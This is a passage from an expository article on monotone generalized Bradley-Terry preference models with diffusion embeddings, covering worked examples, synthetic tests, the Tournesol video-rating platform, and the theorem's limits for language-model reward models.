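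Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues address this with linear GBT models with diffusion priors, which use two kinds of information about the items. One is a list of similarities. For every pair of items that the developer considers similar, the loss gains a term

$$\tfrac12\, w_{ab}\,\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)^2$$

where the weight w_ab says how similar they are. The weights form a Laplacian matrix L, which has −w_ab off the diagonal and the sum of each item's weights on it.

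In the Gaussian example, the tie between b and c added ½(s(b) − s(c))² to the loss, the same term that a similarity of weight 1 would add. If nobody had compared c but the developer had declared it similar to b with weight 1, c's score would still have been −r/8.

With separate scores, such similarities always preserve monotonicity, because a similarity adds w_ab to the coefficient of x_a − x_b in the equations above and the four steps still work.

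### Heat and random walks

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues interpret the equations as a flow of heat. Each item is an object whose temperature represents the change in its score. Comparisons and similarities conduct heat between objects, while the penalty lets heat leak to surroundings at temperature zero. Strengthening the verdict for a over b acts as a heat pump that moves heat from b to a. Once the temperatures settle, a is the warmest object and b is the coldest.

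Their proof about the inverse matrix uses a random walk on the same network. At each step the walk either moves to a connected item or stops. In the Gaussian example, a walk at a or c stops or moves to b with equal probability, and a walk at b stops, moves to a or moves to c with probability one third each. A walk that starts at a ends there with probability 5/8, and one that starts at b ends at a with probability 2/8. The difference, 3/8, is the rate at which a's score rises with r. This difference cannot be negative in any such network, because a walk from b has to reach a before it can end there.

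### Embeddings that keep the guarantee

The other kind of information is an embedding for each item. The scores are linear in the embeddings, and the penalty is on the weights instead of the scores. The linear example failed in this setting, so the embeddings have to satisfy a condition.

Let X be the Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products of the items' embeddings. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues define a diffusion embedding as one for which, for every λ > 0, the inverse of X + λI has two properties:

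- No entry off the diagonal is positive.
- Each diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the other entries in its row.

Their main theorem is that a linear GBT model with a diffusion embedding is monotone for any root law, prior variance and set of similarities.

The reason is easiest to see when X itself has an inverse with these properties. The smallest penalty on the weights that can produce a vector of scores s is then

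$$\frac{1}{2v}\, s^{\top} X^{-1} s$$

This is the same as a separate penalty on each score plus a set of similarities between items, so the four-step proof already works for the embedding. Adding λI to the Gram matrix and letting λ shrink to zero extends the proof to Gram matrices that have no inverse. Inner products in a diffusion embedding are never negative, so the embedding can express that two items are alike but not that they are opposites.

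Sorting items into separate categories produces a diffusion embedding. For videos, the categories could be YouTube channels, and a video's score would be its channel's score plus s times a score of its own. In the Gaussian model with v = 1 and s = 1, if a rater prefers video a, with strength r, to video b from another channel, then a scores 2r/5 and b scores −2r/5. An uncompared video from a's channel scores r/5, but would score zero in the model without categories.

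Two overlapping sets of categories can break the guarantee, even though either would be safe alone. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues give a counterexample with the embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 1), where the first feature could mark a topic and the second a channel. If raters have compared each pair once in the Gaussian model, raising the strength of the verdict for a over b by 1 changes the scores of a, b and c by −1/8, −1/2 and −3/8. The verdict counts against the channel, which lowers c, and the comparison between a and c then lowers a too.

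### Repairing the linear example

In the linear example with a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 0), the model can rank a above b only by lowering a weight that both items share. We can fix this by giving each item its own coordinate, set to s, so that a becomes (1, 0, s, 0) and b becomes (2, 0, 0, s). This appends s times the identity matrix to the embeddings.

The inner product of a and b is still 2, but their squared lengths grow to 1 + s² and 4 + s². For two items, monotonicity requires the inner product to be at most the smaller squared length, so the pair is monotone once s² is at least 1.

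The table gives the scores in the Gaussian model after one verdict of strength 1 for a over b. Item c has features (0, 1), and item d has the same features as a but was not compared. Items c and d each also have their own extra number.

| s² | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.83 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
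| 4 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.10 |

The score of a stops falling at s² = 1 and rises when s² is larger. But the score of d falls in every row, because the model still scores the shared feature negatively. The guarantee covers only the winning item, so the scores of similar items can fall.

The threshold also depends on the number of items. If n items have the same features as a, a guarantee for every dataset needs s² to be at least n, because raters might judge all n items equal many times, which forces their scores together. The items' own numbers then average out, and the group behaves like a single item with s²/n in place of s².

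The larger s is, the less the model can generalise. In the table, the score of d is −1/(2 + 2s²). With 100 items like a, s² has to be at least 100, and a comparison between a and b then changes the score of an uncompared item by at most about 0.005.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that any embedding becomes monotone if the identity part is large enough relative to the features. How large it must be depends on the similarities and on the comparisons already in the data, so the theorem does not give a single setting that guarantees monotonicity for every dataset.

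### Tests on synthetic data

Appending the identity matrix also helped in the experiments on random embeddings. Noticeably more of the embeddings guaranteed monotonicity, though not all did.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues then measured how accurately their models recover known scores. They simulated true scores and comparisons, fitted several models, and calculated the squared error after centring the true and estimated scores on zero.

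One test used 25 items and 500 comparisons. The true scores combined random features with a separate term for each item. A model with both parts had lower errors than a model with only features or only separate scores, which is unsurprising because the data came from exactly this kind of model. The main theorem also doesn't cover the combined model in this test, since random features often have negative inner products.

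The other test is more relevant to the guarantee. It used 20 items grouped into categories. The model that included the categories, which is provably monotone, needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy than the model with only separate scores. But it was supplied with the correct categories, root law and prior variance, which a developer with real raters would have to guess. Neither test used human judgements.

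### Scoring videos collaboratively

The researchers developed these models for Tournesol, an online platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones a recommendation system should promote. The project's white paper, *Tournesol* (2021), describes how a contributor moves a slider between 0 and 100 for each criterion. The platform subtracts 50 from the position and divides by 50, which gives a verdict between −1 and 1.

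Tournesol later adopted a GBT model with a uniform root law. It also reduced the scale to 21 positions, to balance detail against keeping the choice manageable for contributors. In simulations with 500 items, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that the error fell toward that of a continuous scale as the number of positions grew.

Tournesol is still active. Its browser extension, updated in May 2026, lets people compare videos they have just watched.

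Tournesol is a good use for a monotone model because contributors care about the ranking and can see when a vote backfires. The number of videos is manageable, and channels provide natural categories. But the theorem covers only the step from one contributor's comparisons to that contributor's scores. Combining the scores of many contributors needs a separate guarantee.

### The distance to language models

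The closest equivalent of linear GBT in language model training is a reward model whose lower layers stay frozen. Its embeddings are fixed and its scores are linear, so a developer could give every response in the preference data a number of its own, as in the repair. But nobody has compared the new responses that the language model generates, so their own numbers contribute nothing and their rewards depend only on the shared features. Item d was in the same position, and its score fell in every row of the table. The repair would therefore protect the responses in the dataset but not the new ones, which the language model learns from.

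Scoring responses by category would avoid this problem but lose detail. Suppose a reward model sorted responses into refusals and compliant answers. The refusal score would cancel out in a comparison between two refusals, so that comparison alone could not raise the reward for complying. But the model would give every new refusal the same reward, however rude or unhelpful it was.

If developers also train the lower layers, the embeddings change at every step, and a condition that held at the start may fail later. Checking the condition is also impractical, because the Gram matrix would need a row for every possible response.

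GBT models also have no generation step, so their guarantee does not cover the second stage of RLHF, which can go wrong even with a monotone reward model.

No published work appears to extend the theorem to neural reward models. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues name the restriction to diffusion embeddings as the main limitation of their theory.
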